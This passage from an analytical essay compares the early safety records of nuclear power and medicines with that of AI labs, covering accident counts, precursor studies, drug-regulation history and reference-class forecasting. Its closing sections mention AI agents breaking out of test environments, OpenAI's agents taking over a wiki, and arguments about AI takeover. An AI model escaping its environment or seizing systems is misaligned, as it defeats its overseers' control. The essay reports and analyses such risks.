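An observer in 1960 would not have known about the worst nuclear accident up to then, the Kyshtym explosion. It happened in a closed city that Soviet maps left out, and the government told the public nothing. The CIA had reports of it within a few years but kept them secret. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989.

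The British government couldn't hide the Windscale fire, because it had to stop local farmers from selling contaminated milk, but it withheld much of the explanation. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that the official inquiry's full report would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, so he published a milder summary. The full report came out in 1988.

Secrecy also kept warnings from people who needed them. In 1975, some fuel melted in a power reactor at Leningrad of the same type as Chernobyl's. Soviet authorities told the staff of similar reactors little about what had gone wrong, much as United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA's pilots.

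### The 1975 prediction

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts how likely a catastrophic reactor accident was. They suggested about one in a million per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

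The commission later paid for a proper calculation, which its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). A team of about 60 people under Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years working out how the two main types of American reactor could fail. They drew *event trees*, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch each time a safety system either works or doesn't. For each safety system they drew a *fault tree*, which traces the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could disable it. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch and added the results for every branch that ended in a melted core. The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, the country would have about a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

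By then, American reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only melt rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, so nearly all the confidence in it had to come from the calculation.

Such calculations can be badly wrong when failures share a cause. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) gives the example of the 13 backup generators at Fukushima. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In March 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them, and three reactors melted down.

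Critics attacked the 1975 study almost immediately. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised its method but called some of its calculations "indefensible", and complained that its summary was written in "soothing tones" that didn't reflect the uncertainty. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes how the agency disowned the summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later.

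### One accident in 400 reactor-years

American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, according to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (WASH-1400 was the study's official number). At a rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts was 0.02, so the chance of at least one was about 2 percent.

One accident is weak evidence against the study's estimate. If the true rate had been 1 in 2,000, exactly one core melt in 400 reactor-years would have been about eight times as probable as under the study's rate, a smaller likelihood ratio than the 27 to 1 in the example of the two labs. The study had also warned that the probabilities in its main graphs could be wrong by a factor of five. At five times the study's rate, or 1 in 4,000, the chance of a core melt by March 1979 was nearly 10 percent.

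The timing of the test also favoured the critics, because a failure rate looks worst just after a failure. American power reactors have not had another core melt since. By the end of 2011 they had run for 3,731 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 17 percent, so the American record alone no longer contradicts the prediction.

Defenders of the study found a quicker way to reduce the accident's effect on the observed rate, which was to count more reactors. *WASH-1400* (1981) compares the prediction with three sets of data: American commercial reactors, similar reactors worldwide, and all of these plus the US Navy's. Each step added years of operation but no known core melts, so the rate fell. Including the Navy's reactors is debatable, since they are smaller and have military crews.

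Wellock points out that the study had correctly identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as major causes of core melts, and Three Mile Island involved both. Official inquiries into the accident therefore recommended more use of the study's method. The regulator gradually came to value the method for finding weak points in reactors, which does not require an accurate final probability.

### Counting core melts

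Later researchers counted accidents instead of predicting them, and still disagreed. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years of commercial power worldwide up to 2011, or about 1 in 3,700. With so few accidents, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. Raju counted eight in 15,247 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives 3 to 5 in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

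Part of the disagreement is about Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting counted its three meltdowns as one accident because they had the same cause. Raju counted three because the operating time in the denominator includes all three reactors. Raju's method suits estimating how likely a particular reactor is to melt down, while Rose and Sweeting's suits estimating how often the world should expect a nuclear disaster.

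The lists also contain different accidents. Raju included partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Rose and Sweeting, who took their core melts from a list in The Guardian and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, did not count these three, but they included a 1967 accident in Scotland that Raju left out. Neither list includes Leningrad. Adding it to the combined lists gives eight accidents, even if Fukushima counts only once. Rose and Sweeting counted only four of the eight and Raju six, although both lists were compiled decades after most of the accidents.

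All these counts give a rate several times higher than the 1975 estimate, though that estimate was never meant for reactors like Chernobyl's. Some official predictions were less optimistic. Rose and Sweeting report that later American and German studies of particular reactors gave average rates between 1 in 250,000 and about 1 in 2,900. The highest of these is close to the observed rate.

Raju mainly criticized the makers of new reactors, who claimed core-damage rates between 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 10 million. Raju calculated that, given the historical record, rates this low were almost impossible. Because the accidents had happened in older designs, Raju repeated the calculation with a model in which safety improved over time, and still found that the makers' figures were not credible.

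But that model assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early days. The makers claim a rate more than 700 times lower than the average Raju observed, so the assumption largely ruled out their claims. Flying became about 1,400 times safer in the nine decades after 1929. The makers can't prove their figures from experience. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 1 in 1.4 million would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without a core melt, and the world's reactors accumulate fewer than 500 reactor-years annually.

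### Fewer accidents, larger bills

Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so several researchers also counted smaller events. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of accidents and incidents in Sovacool's list fell from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 per 250 in 2010. The Guardian's shorter list showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting say in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) that their results support the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that major accidents are unavoidable in systems as complex as reactors.

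The largest of these studies, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), collected 216 events from 1952 to 2014, including some at uranium mills, fuel factories and waste stores, and measured each by its cost in dollars. Events costing at least $20 million became much less frequent after the 1970s and levelled off at about 3 per 1,000 reactors a year. Chernobyl and Fukushima accounted for 84 percent of the total cost. Wheatley and colleagues concluded that reforms had reduced the number of moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones.

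Three researchers estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. Nine months earlier, using 174 events, they had estimated a 50 percent chance within 50 years. Forecasts that depend on one or two enormous accidents can change a lot when researchers add data or adjust the model.

All these studies used incomplete records. Governments must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about events at level 2 or above on its seven-level scale, but the agency makes each report public for only 12 months. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses a list that researchers rebuilt from published literature, because no authoritative public history existed. Wheatley and colleagues note that French operators report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 as significant for safety, yet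 hardly any appear in the IAEA's database. The agency also promotes nuclear energy, so outsiders have a reason to want an independent list.

Rose and Sweeting tested whether the missing events were spread evenly across countries by comparing each country's recorded accidents with its reactor-years. Most countries fitted the same accident rate. At that rate, the United States would have had about 15 accidents, but the list contained 54 American accidents. They could not tell whether American reactors were less safe or accidents there were recorded more thoroughly.

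Better recording probably explains much of the gap. Sovacool's list uses an American definition of a major accident, which includes any that causes more than $50,000 of damage, and the later database drew on English-language newspaper articles. Anyone who ranked countries by the number of accidents on the list would have put the United States far above the Soviet Union, which had hidden the accidents at Kyshtym and Leningrad.

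### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear power's record looks much better when measured by deaths instead of core meltdowns. By the end of 2011 the world's reactors had generated roughly 70,000 terawatt-hours of electricity (a large reactor produces seven or eight a year). Chernobyl may eventually kill between 4,000 and 16,000 people, and the evacuation around Fukushima killed about 600. Together that is 0.07 to 0.24 deaths per terawatt-hour. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, at least a hundred times the nuclear rate. The nuclear figure leaves out deaths in uranium mining, but including them would still leave it far below the figure for coal.

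The two measures differ because most core melts kill nobody. The 1975 study had predicted this, and Three Mile Island fitted the prediction. Someone choosing between a nuclear plant and a coal plant should care more about deaths than core melts, though death counts leave out the cost of abandoned towns. Wheatley and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion.

Deaths are a poor measure of how well operators control a reactor. At the end of 1985, four months before Chernobyl exploded, commercial nuclear power had killed very few people, so its death rate looked excellent. A complete list of core melts would have been a better warning, since it would have included accidents in Scotland, France, Leningrad and Pennsylvania.

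### Adding up the near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misunderstood their instruments. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was running near full power.

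*Precursor analysis* uses near misses like this one to estimate the rate of accidents that have hardly ever happened. The first large study was by Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, who worked in four steps:

1. They screened about 19,400 reports that American plants had filed on events between 1969 and 1979, and chose 529 for detailed review.
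2. They kept 169 as precursors. In each of these, an important safety function had failed, several had weakened, or something unusual had happened, such as a total loss of outside power.
3. For each precursor, they drew an event tree of what else would have had to fail before the core suffered severe damage, and calculated the probability of all those failures.
4. They used the sum of these probabilities, together with the reactors' operating time, to estimate a rate per reactor-year.

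The third step depends on the kind of event. If a plant loses outside power, the analyst needs only the chance that the remaining safety systems fail too. If an inspector finds a broken emergency pump that nobody has needed, the analyst must also estimate how likely an emergency was while the pump was broken. Suppose it was broken for a tenth of a year, the plant loses power once every five years, and the backup fails one time in 100. The probability of core damage is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. A hundred such events would add 0.02 core-damage accidents to the total, even though no core was damaged.

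The estimated rate was between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, according to the NRC. That is 34 to 90 times the 1975 estimate for core melts, a slightly narrower category. Three Mile Island, which counted as a full accident, made up about half of the total. A loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, started by a worker using a candle to look for air leaks, also contributed heavily. Even without Three Mile Island, the near misses suggested a rate more than ten times the 1975 estimate.

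The NRC later acknowledged that the high estimate was controversial. According to the study's preface, it could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. Later experience suggests that reactors either were safer than the estimate implied or soon became so. American power reactors ran for about 3,300 reactor-years between Three Mile Island and the end of 2011 without a severe core-damage accident. Even the bottom of the estimate's range implied five or six such accidents, and a less than 0.4 percent chance of having none. Minarick and Kukielka had expected the changes after Three Mile Island to reduce the risk considerably, so the lack of accidents doesn't prove that their figure was wrong for the 1970s.

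The method also depends on what plants reported. Reporting rules varied between plants and changed during the period, and Minarick and Kukielka accepted that they might have missed some events. They thought the most serious events would have reached the regulator anyway. Plant reports are a much better source than newspapers, because plants had to report faults that harmed nobody and that no journalist would have noticed.

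The regulator continued the programme. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* describes 58 events from 1980 and 1981, analysed with a revised method. In a later volume of the same title, Forester describes 109 events from 1982 and 1983, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to severe core damage. The number nearly doubled, but the count alone doesn't show that reactors became more dangerous, because it gives every precursor equal weight. An event with a one-in-a-hundred chance of severe core damage adds 10,000 times as much to the estimated risk as an event with a one-in-a-million chance, but each counts as one precursor.

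## The early safety record of pharmaceuticals

Drug companies can test a medicine on animals and volunteers before they sell it, instead of learning how dangerous it is from accidents. In 1937, no American law required such tests. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. After a salesman reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version, the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. That September and October, "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed more than 100 people in 15 states, according to the FDA, the American drug regulator.

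The FDA had no power to punish a company for selling an unsafe drug, but it could seize the bottles because the name "elixir" was reserved for medicines containing alcohol. It sent out most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find them. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that they saved as many as 4,000 lives, nearly forty times the number of people the drug had killed. A list of drug disasters includes the deaths but leaves out the lives saved. Congress responded to the disaster with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

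The next famous disaster involved Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the government licensed on 12 April 1955. Six companies made the vaccine by killing the virus with formaldehyde. At Cutter Laboratories in California, clumped proteins protected some of the virus from the formaldehyde, and more than 200,000 children received vaccine from the faulty process. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April. According to the writer Dave Roos, the surgeon general halted all polio vaccination on 8 May. *The Cutter Incident* counts 40,000 cases of polio, with 200 children paralysed and 10 dead. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* puts the number of people paralysed at about 164, or roughly one for every 1,200 children vaccinated.

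Cutter had found live virus in several earlier batches and thrown them away. Federal officials didn't know, because manufacturers had to submit test results only for the batches they wanted to sell. Each batch that Cutter submitted had passed its tests, but the full record would have shown that the company could not reliably kill the virus. The government then tightened its testing and supervision of vaccine makers.

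### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that also relieved morning sickness. Companies promoted it to pregnant women without testing whether it could harm a foetus, and it caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, the application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the FDA. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that she and two colleagues found badly translated German documents, gaps in the description of the drug's composition, and no data on long-term effects. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to clinical evidence. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time, so Kelsey kept objecting and asking for more data. Merrell withdrew the application after doctors abroad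 linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961.

Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because she had concluded that Merrell had not shown it was safe. She did not know that it caused birth defects. Her decision looks so good now because dozens of other countries approved the drug. If every country had refused it, nobody would have learned what it did to babies, and Kelsey might be remembered as an official who held up a useful sleeping pill. Even with her refusal, the United States had an estimated 17 affected births because doctors had given patients trial samples and some mothers had obtained the drug abroad, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

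Comparing countries can also show that a regulator is too cautious. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years before they reached American patients. People who suffer because a good drug arrives late seldom know that the delay harmed them, so lists of a regulator's mistakes rarely include these cases.

HowStuffWorks' *Frances Kelsey Stopped Thalidomide in Its Tracks, and Changed the FDA Forever* suggests that the public might never have noticed Kelsey's work without a 1962 Washington Post article by Morton Mintz. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying since 1959 to make companies prove that their drugs worked, and Mintz later wrote in *FDA and Panalba* (1969) that the thalidomide catastrophe rescued the proposals "from oblivion". President Kennedy signed them into law on 10 October 1962.

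The best-known part of the 1962 law therefore dealt with a different problem from the one that had frightened the public. Thalidomide did help people sleep, and Kelsey had already stopped it under the 1938 safety rule. But the law also ended automatic approval, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had run out of time.

### Reviewing the whole market

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out which of them worked. The academy's Drug Efficacy Study had 30 panels, with 180 members in total, who judged each claim on a drug's label separately. They reviewed about 4,000 products from 237 companies, whether or not anyone had complained about the products.

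According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), the panels examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. They judged only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed.

A different count from the same review is much more favorable to the industry than those figures, which make it sound almost fraudulent. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of roughly 3,400 products, or 65 percent, effective for at least one use, according to Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Most of the drugs did something useful, even though most of the claims went beyond the evidence. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since companies that had never needed to run a proper trial often hadn't run one.

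The review found that ineffective drugs were far more common than poisonous ones. They rarely made headlines, because a patient who takes a useless pill and stays ill will usually blame the illness. A critic who knew only about the elixir, the Cutter vaccine and thalidomide would therefore have expected poisonous drugs to be the industry's main failing. Smaller samples had also understated how many drugs were ineffective. In March 1962 Kennedy told Congress that more than 20 percent of the new drugs listed by the American Medical Association since 1956 had failed to live up to at least one claim. In the full review, nearly 90 percent of products fell short on at least one claim. The earlier figure was lower partly because the association's list left out combination drugs, many of which did badly.

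Even this review was incomplete. The FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, but more than half of those drugs had left the market before the panels began. If companies had dropped their worst products, the review made the industry's earlier record look better than it was. Many older drugs were exempt. For every drug with its own clearance, there were about five similar ones, and companies had sold many of these without applying to the FDA.

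The FDA applied the panels' findings to these copies too. By May 1972 it had withdrawn 452 approvals, which removed another 1,473 copies from the market, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1973). But after decades of judging individual drugs, the agency still had no list of everything on sale and did not know how many drugs there were, so Congress passed another law in 1972 requiring manufacturers to list their products.

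The work is unfinished. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision as recently as 27 May 2026 and lists five open cases. Companies can keep selling the drugs in those cases until the agency decides.

### The studies in Upjohn's files

Like the audits of AI labs, the review relied partly on what companies chose to hand over. Panalba, an antibiotic Upjohn had sold since 1957, shows what companies could leave out. It combined tetracycline, which worked against many infections, with another antibiotic, novobiocin. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, testified that about one in five patients who took novobiocin could expect an allergic or similar reaction. A smaller number suffered severe liver damage or blood disorders.

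In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies that the company had sponsored in 1960 and earlier. In one, 50 pneumonia patients did no better on Panalba than on tetracycline alone. FDA rules had required Upjohn to submit such material in 1964 and again in 1966. The company replied that "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from the studies.

Upjohn and another manufacturer offered testimonials instead of trials. They asked doctors to write to the FDA and produced almost 3,500 letters supporting their combination drugs, some with wording the companies had suggested. The FDA received ten letters supporting its position. Even if every letter was sincere, the total was little evidence of whether the drugs worked, because the companies had asked for praise. All 30 members of the five panels that reviewed such combinations thought the drugs should come off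 the market. Panalba came off the market in 1970.

### How many side effects reach the regulator

Trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators also ask doctors, patients and companies to report suspected ones after a drug goes on sale. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked for side effects themselves, for example in hospital records, and then checked how many of the cases had been reported. In the median study, 94 percent had not been.

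That makes the typical inclusion probability 6 percent, or one report for every 17 side effects. But in the middle half of the estimates, between 82 and 98 percent of side effects went unreported, so 100 reports could represent about 560 side effects or 5,000. Someone who compared two drugs by their reports alone could easily misjudge which caused more side effects.

Doctors often don't report even the most serious drug reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and only 4 percent of them were reported to the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Doctors may be too busy treating the patient, unsure which drug caused the reaction, or convinced that the regulator already knows about the danger.

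Under-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports to the FDA of serious side effects rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Greater use of medicines therefore explains only part of the rise. But if people had been reporting 6 percent of cases, better reporting could have raised the number of reports up to 17-fold with no increase in injuries.

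### What publicity does to the count

When a drug is in the news for a side effect, doctors ask about it, patients mention symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, and lawyers look for clients. Reports of the side effect can therefore rise even if the drug is no more dangerous than before, just as reports about a runway can rise after an aviation alert.

Publicity can also make people blame a drug for symptoms it did not cause. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a case from New Zealand, where the maker of a common thyroid medicine changed the tablets' inactive ingredients in 2007. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. After heavy media coverage of the change, they received more than 1,400 in 18 months, about 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate, although tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets.

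Better reporting could raise the count at most about 17-fold, so it can't explain such a jump. Some patients may have needed a different dose, but many probably attributed ordinary tiredness or headaches to the tablets. The same risk applies to AI incident counts drawn from the news, because coverage of one failure can prompt people to look for others like it.

### Trials that companies kept to themselves

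Companies favoured good news when they decided which trials to publish. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, could measure this because American companies have to register their trials with the FDA and submit the results if they want approval. They compared 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, with what had appeared in medical journals:

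| What happened to the trial | FDA judged it positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

The FDA judged 51 percent of the trials positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those, or 94 percent, appeared to be positive. Unpublished bad results explain only part of the difference, because 11 of the disappointing trials were published in a way that made them look successful.

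The drugs still beat placebos when Turner and colleagues combined all the FDA's data, but the journals made the average benefit look about a third larger than it was. Nobody could have discovered the size of this exaggeration by reading the journals more carefully, because the missing trials were in the regulator's files.

Published trials also often leave out information about harm. In one review of articles in six leading medical journals, 27 percent gave no information on severe side effects, and 47 percent did not say how many patients dropped out because of side effects.

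### Safety problems after approval

How often modern drugs fail depends heavily on what counts as failure. Regulators or companies withdrew fewer than 2 percent of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. But withdrawal is the last resort, and a drug with a serious problem can stay on sale with a stronger warning.

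Downing and colleagues (2017) used a broader definition in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, counting withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed" warnings (the most serious kind on an American label) and public safety announcements by the FDA. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. At least one such event affected 71 of the products, or 32 percent. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

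This is a useful base rate because it covers every new product, including those that never made the news, in a mature industry with compulsory trials and a powerful regulator. Almost a third of the products still turned out to have a risk that needed a new warning. Half of the affected products went more than 4.2 years before their first safety event, so a clean record in a drug's first few years is only weak evidence that it is safe.

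Many of these events don't suggest that anyone was careless. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the side effect. A new warning may therefore mean that the monitoring worked, and a regulator that paid less attention would have issued fewer warnings.

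The pattern of safety events gives some reason to worry about deadlines. Products that the FDA approved just before its decision deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety events. But products with the shortest reviews, under 200 days, had less than half the rate of the others, perhaps because the FDA can decide quickly when the evidence is clear.

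## How the labs compare with the three industries

In testimony to Congress, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the AI models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed or misused. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky call the comparison disingenuous from someone who puts the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. They disagree with Amodei about which reference class AI belongs to, and how to interpret a list of lab failures depends largely on that choice.

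### The reference class problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who plan a project tend to underestimate its cost and duration. *Planning for the planning fallacy* attributes this to the "inside view", in which planners consider only the details of their own project. Someone who takes the "outside view" asks how similar projects turned out.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into a method called *reference class forecasting*. *From Nobel Prize to project management* presents its first practical use. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind and works out how far each one overran. If half of 50 comparable railways cost at least 40 percent more than their builders had predicted, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 40 percent to the estimate. Cantarelli, Davis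 and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits, even for construction.

The method doesn't determine which projects count as similar. Like the insurer's nineteen-year-old farmhand, any case belongs to several classes, and the data often don't show which one is right. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Google's Gemini, for example, is software, and all software has bugs, so its failures look ordinary. It is also a technology whose makers think it could become extremely dangerous, which makes it more like a reactor. If it is an early version of a superintelligence, no project in its class has been completed.

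The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed choosing between reference classes with Akaike's Information Criterion, as a University of Kent blog post explains. The criterion favors the model with the lowest value of 2k − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the probability of the observed data under that model. Splitting a class in two usually adds one quantity to estimate, so the split is worthwhile only if it raises ln(L) by more than 1. This test helps with thousands of house prices, but three industries are far too few for it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that statistics can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. That limit applies to predicting the future of AI, which is a single case.

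### Same age, same use or same knowledge

Even someone who accepts aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as the right comparison has to decide which year of their history to use.

One way to compare the labs with the other industries is by years since first commercial use. ChatGPT was four years old in November 2026. American airmail reached the same age in 1922, when freelance pilots had 122 accidents with about 600 planes and no federal agency regulated flying. The labs look fairly careful compared with that, but worse compared with nuclear power, which had government licensing from the start and no meltdown at an ordinary power station in its first four years. The method doesn't work for medicines, because people have sold them for thousands of years.

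AI looks much older when measured by use instead of years. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 243 million Americans used a chatbot each week in December 2025. That is about 1,400 times the number of passengers scheduled American airlines carried in all of 1929, although a conversation and a flight are not equivalent units of use. A product with so many users is hardly experimental, so a modern medicine may be a fairer comparison than an early airliner. Almost a third of new American drugs later need a serious new warning or other safety action, so finding faults after release is normal for medicines too. But those drugs had already gone through compulsory trials, which chatbots had not. AI agents that work alone for hours are also much newer than chatbots.

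The labs look worst when compared on what they knew about the danger. The Massengill company sold its poisonous elixir because nobody there had checked whether the solvent was toxic. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" shortly before co-founding OpenAI, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records in its supplement. Reactor builders also knew early that a catastrophe was possible, and they had a regulator and experimental reactors before they sold electricity. A company that expects a catastrophe has less excuse for adding safeguards late than one that did not foresee one.

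However, AI may be at an earlier stage than any of the three industries in understanding how the technology works, as opposed to knowing that it is dangerous. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also from the supplement, describes the world's first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. It had no containment building, and high-school dropouts stacked many of the bricks. But Fermi understood the chain reaction well enough to announce in advance which movement of a control rod would start it. The reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, before Fermi shut it down. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that nobody can predict a large AI model's behaviour nearly as well.

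### The four records side by side

The table compares the American record of each older industry in its early decades with the labs' record up to December 2026. The periods differ because each industry faced its first serious public reckoning at a different age.

| | Aviation, to 1930 | Nuclear power, to 1979 | Medicines, to 1938 | AI labs, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | 608 deaths in 1930, 32 of them on regular airlines | Three deaths at an army prototype; half a core melted at Three Mile Island | More than 100 deaths from one product; **no figure** for all medicines | Deaths alleged in lawsuits and break-ins at outside organisations; **no reliable total** |
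| Available denominator | Miles and passengers, especially on scheduled lines | Reactor-years at commercial plants | **No figure**; even in 1972 the FDA had no full list of drugs on sale | **No public figure** for most uses; the labs hold the data |
| Outside investigation | By the department that also promoted flying | By official inquiries and, until 1975, an agency that also promoted reactors | By FDA inspectors, with limited powers | Mostly at the lab's invitation |
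| Duty to report | The government had to publish causes from 1926, but stopped identifying individual crashes | Plants reported faults, about 19,400 times from 1969 to 1979 | No duty to report side effects | For some serious incidents, in the EU and California |
| Time to first binding regulator | Eight years from the start of airmail | None; regulation came before commercial power | **No figure**, because the trade has no clear starting date | About three years from ChatGPT, in the EU and California |
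| Testing before release | No federal requirement until 1926 | Prototypes and licensing, but no full calculation of the risk until 1975 | No requirement until 1938 | Labs test their own models, and no American or European regulator has to approve them first |

The labs compare well with early airlines and drug companies on reporting rules, though lawmakers deserve most of the credit. Data on total activity, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate, is much worse for the labs than for aviation and nuclear power. For example, nobody outside the labs can calculate how often an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, while a historian could calculate the airlines' death rate even for 1929.

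These comparisons can test whether the labs take more or less care than other industries did at a similar age, but not whether they take enough. OpenAI's page of 19 cases, for instance, gives the public more detail than the anonymous crash statistics that the Department of Commerce published in the late 1920s. But an airline with an average record in 1929 still killed about one passenger in every 9,600. If AI could kill everyone, a lab could be twice as careful as any industry was at the same age and still not be careful enough.

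The table also records precautions visible to outsiders, which are an imperfect measure of safety. Chicago Pile-1 would have done badly on nearly every row, yet nothing went wrong. Soares and Yudkowsky don't treat that as proof that Fermi was careful enough. They point to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that was about three times as powerful as expected. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

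### If early failure is normal

All three industries had alarming lists of failures in their early decades, and all three later became much safer. A similar list for AI is therefore weak evidence that the labs are on a worse path. Suppose 90 percent of the industries that eventually become safe have such a list when they are young. Even if every industry that stays dangerous has one, the likelihood ratio is only 100/90, or about 1.1. Someone who gave AI a 50 percent chance of staying dangerous before reading the list should raise that to about 53 percent.

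Barnett and colleagues expect companies to make AI safer version by version, as happened with cars, planes and electricity. They see no sharp line between a harmless AI and one that nobody can stop. Microsoft, they say, is already somewhere in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through that middle range too, and think genetically enhanced humans would probably also go through many levels of ability before they could defeat everyone else.

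The evidence about chatbots and self-harm partly supports them. Even if OpenAI graded its own models too generously, the newer ones seem to have behaved better, and public criticism of the older ones probably helped.

The argument makes the existence of the list weaker evidence, but not its details. Aviation's critics in 1930 could learn a lot from how the industry treated its failures. Airline staff, for example, had destroyed a wreck with an inspector's permission. Likewise, the months OpenAI took to tell anyone that its agents had taken over a wiki are better evidence of how careful the company is than the takeover itself. And even if early failures are common in industries that later succeed, failing early doesn't make an industry succeed.

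### If the industries needed disasters

The three industries needed more than time to become safe. After disasters, outsiders forced changes that companies had resisted or neglected. The elixir deaths led to the first law requiring drug companies to show that their products were safe, and thalidomide led to a stricter law. The plane crash that killed Knute Rockne led to the publication of accident causes. Outsiders could force these changes because each disaster killed only a tiny fraction of the population.

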